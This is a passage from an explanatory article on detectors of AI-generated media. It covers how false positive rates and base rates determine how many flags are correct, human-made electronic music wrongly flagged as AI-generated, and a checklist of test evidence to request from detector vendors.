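In this example, f must fall to 1% for half of the flags to be right, and to 0.11% for nine in ten to be right. A stricter threshold lowers f but misses more fakes. At a 1% false positive rate on video, BitMind's detector would find 24 of the 100 fakes and flag 99 real videos, so about 20% of its flags would be right.

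A detector's flags are more reliable for a journalist who checks only suspicious items. If half of those items are fake, 96% of the flags are correct at a false positive rate of 4%, and 88% are correct at a rate of 13%. The same detector can therefore be useful to a fact-checker but unfit for screening every upload.

Musicians already face this problem. VICE, citing Digital Music News, reported that tools such as SubmitHub and ACRCloud had flagged human-made songs as AI-generated. Electronic music, including tracks from the 1980s, was the most affected, along with darkwave and post-punk. Independent artists whose songs are flagged can lose their place on a streaming service or their reputation.

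A detector could plausibly mistake drum machines, sequencers and processed voices for signs of generation, especially if the human-made music in its training data was mostly acoustic. But the report gives no error rates, and electronic musicians may submit more tracks or complain more often. Old recordings would allow a proper test, because nobody could have made a song from 1985 with a modern generator, so every flag on one is a false positive. A tester could run a few thousand such tracks from each genre through a detector, all in the same file format, and compare the false positive rates.

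### What to ask a vendor for

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) argues that a benchmark score supports a claim of real-world protection only after two further steps. The detector has to work on material outside the benchmark, and recognising synthetic media has to prevent deception. A real video with a false caption can deceive people and pass a perfect detector. A buyer should first decide which harm the detector is meant to prevent, then ask for the following:

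1. The name of whoever ran the test, what they sell, and who chose and labelled the items. If other detectors helped to set the labels, the test partly measures agreement with them.
2. The date of the detector and the dates of the test material. Fakes made after the vendor froze the detector are the best test of new generators.
3. The false positive rate and the miss rate at the threshold the product will use, with the number of items behind each. To show that a false positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 real items without a single error.
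4. The number of items on which the detector gave no answer. Chandra and colleagues left such files out when they computed each detector's scores, which can flatter a detector that fails on difficult ones.
5. A trial on the buyer's own real material, after its usual compression and resizing. A newsroom's archive from before modern generators is suitable, and any flag in it deserves a look.
6. Results for real and fake items separately, split by each suspected cue, such as file format, image size, watermark, opening silence, background music, language or source.

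For the last item, the vendor should include matched versions of the same files, for example with and without a watermark, and report how the scores of each class shift. Every combination also needs enough files. A measured false positive rate of 4% is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way with 100 real recordings in a group, and by a little over 1 point with 1,000.
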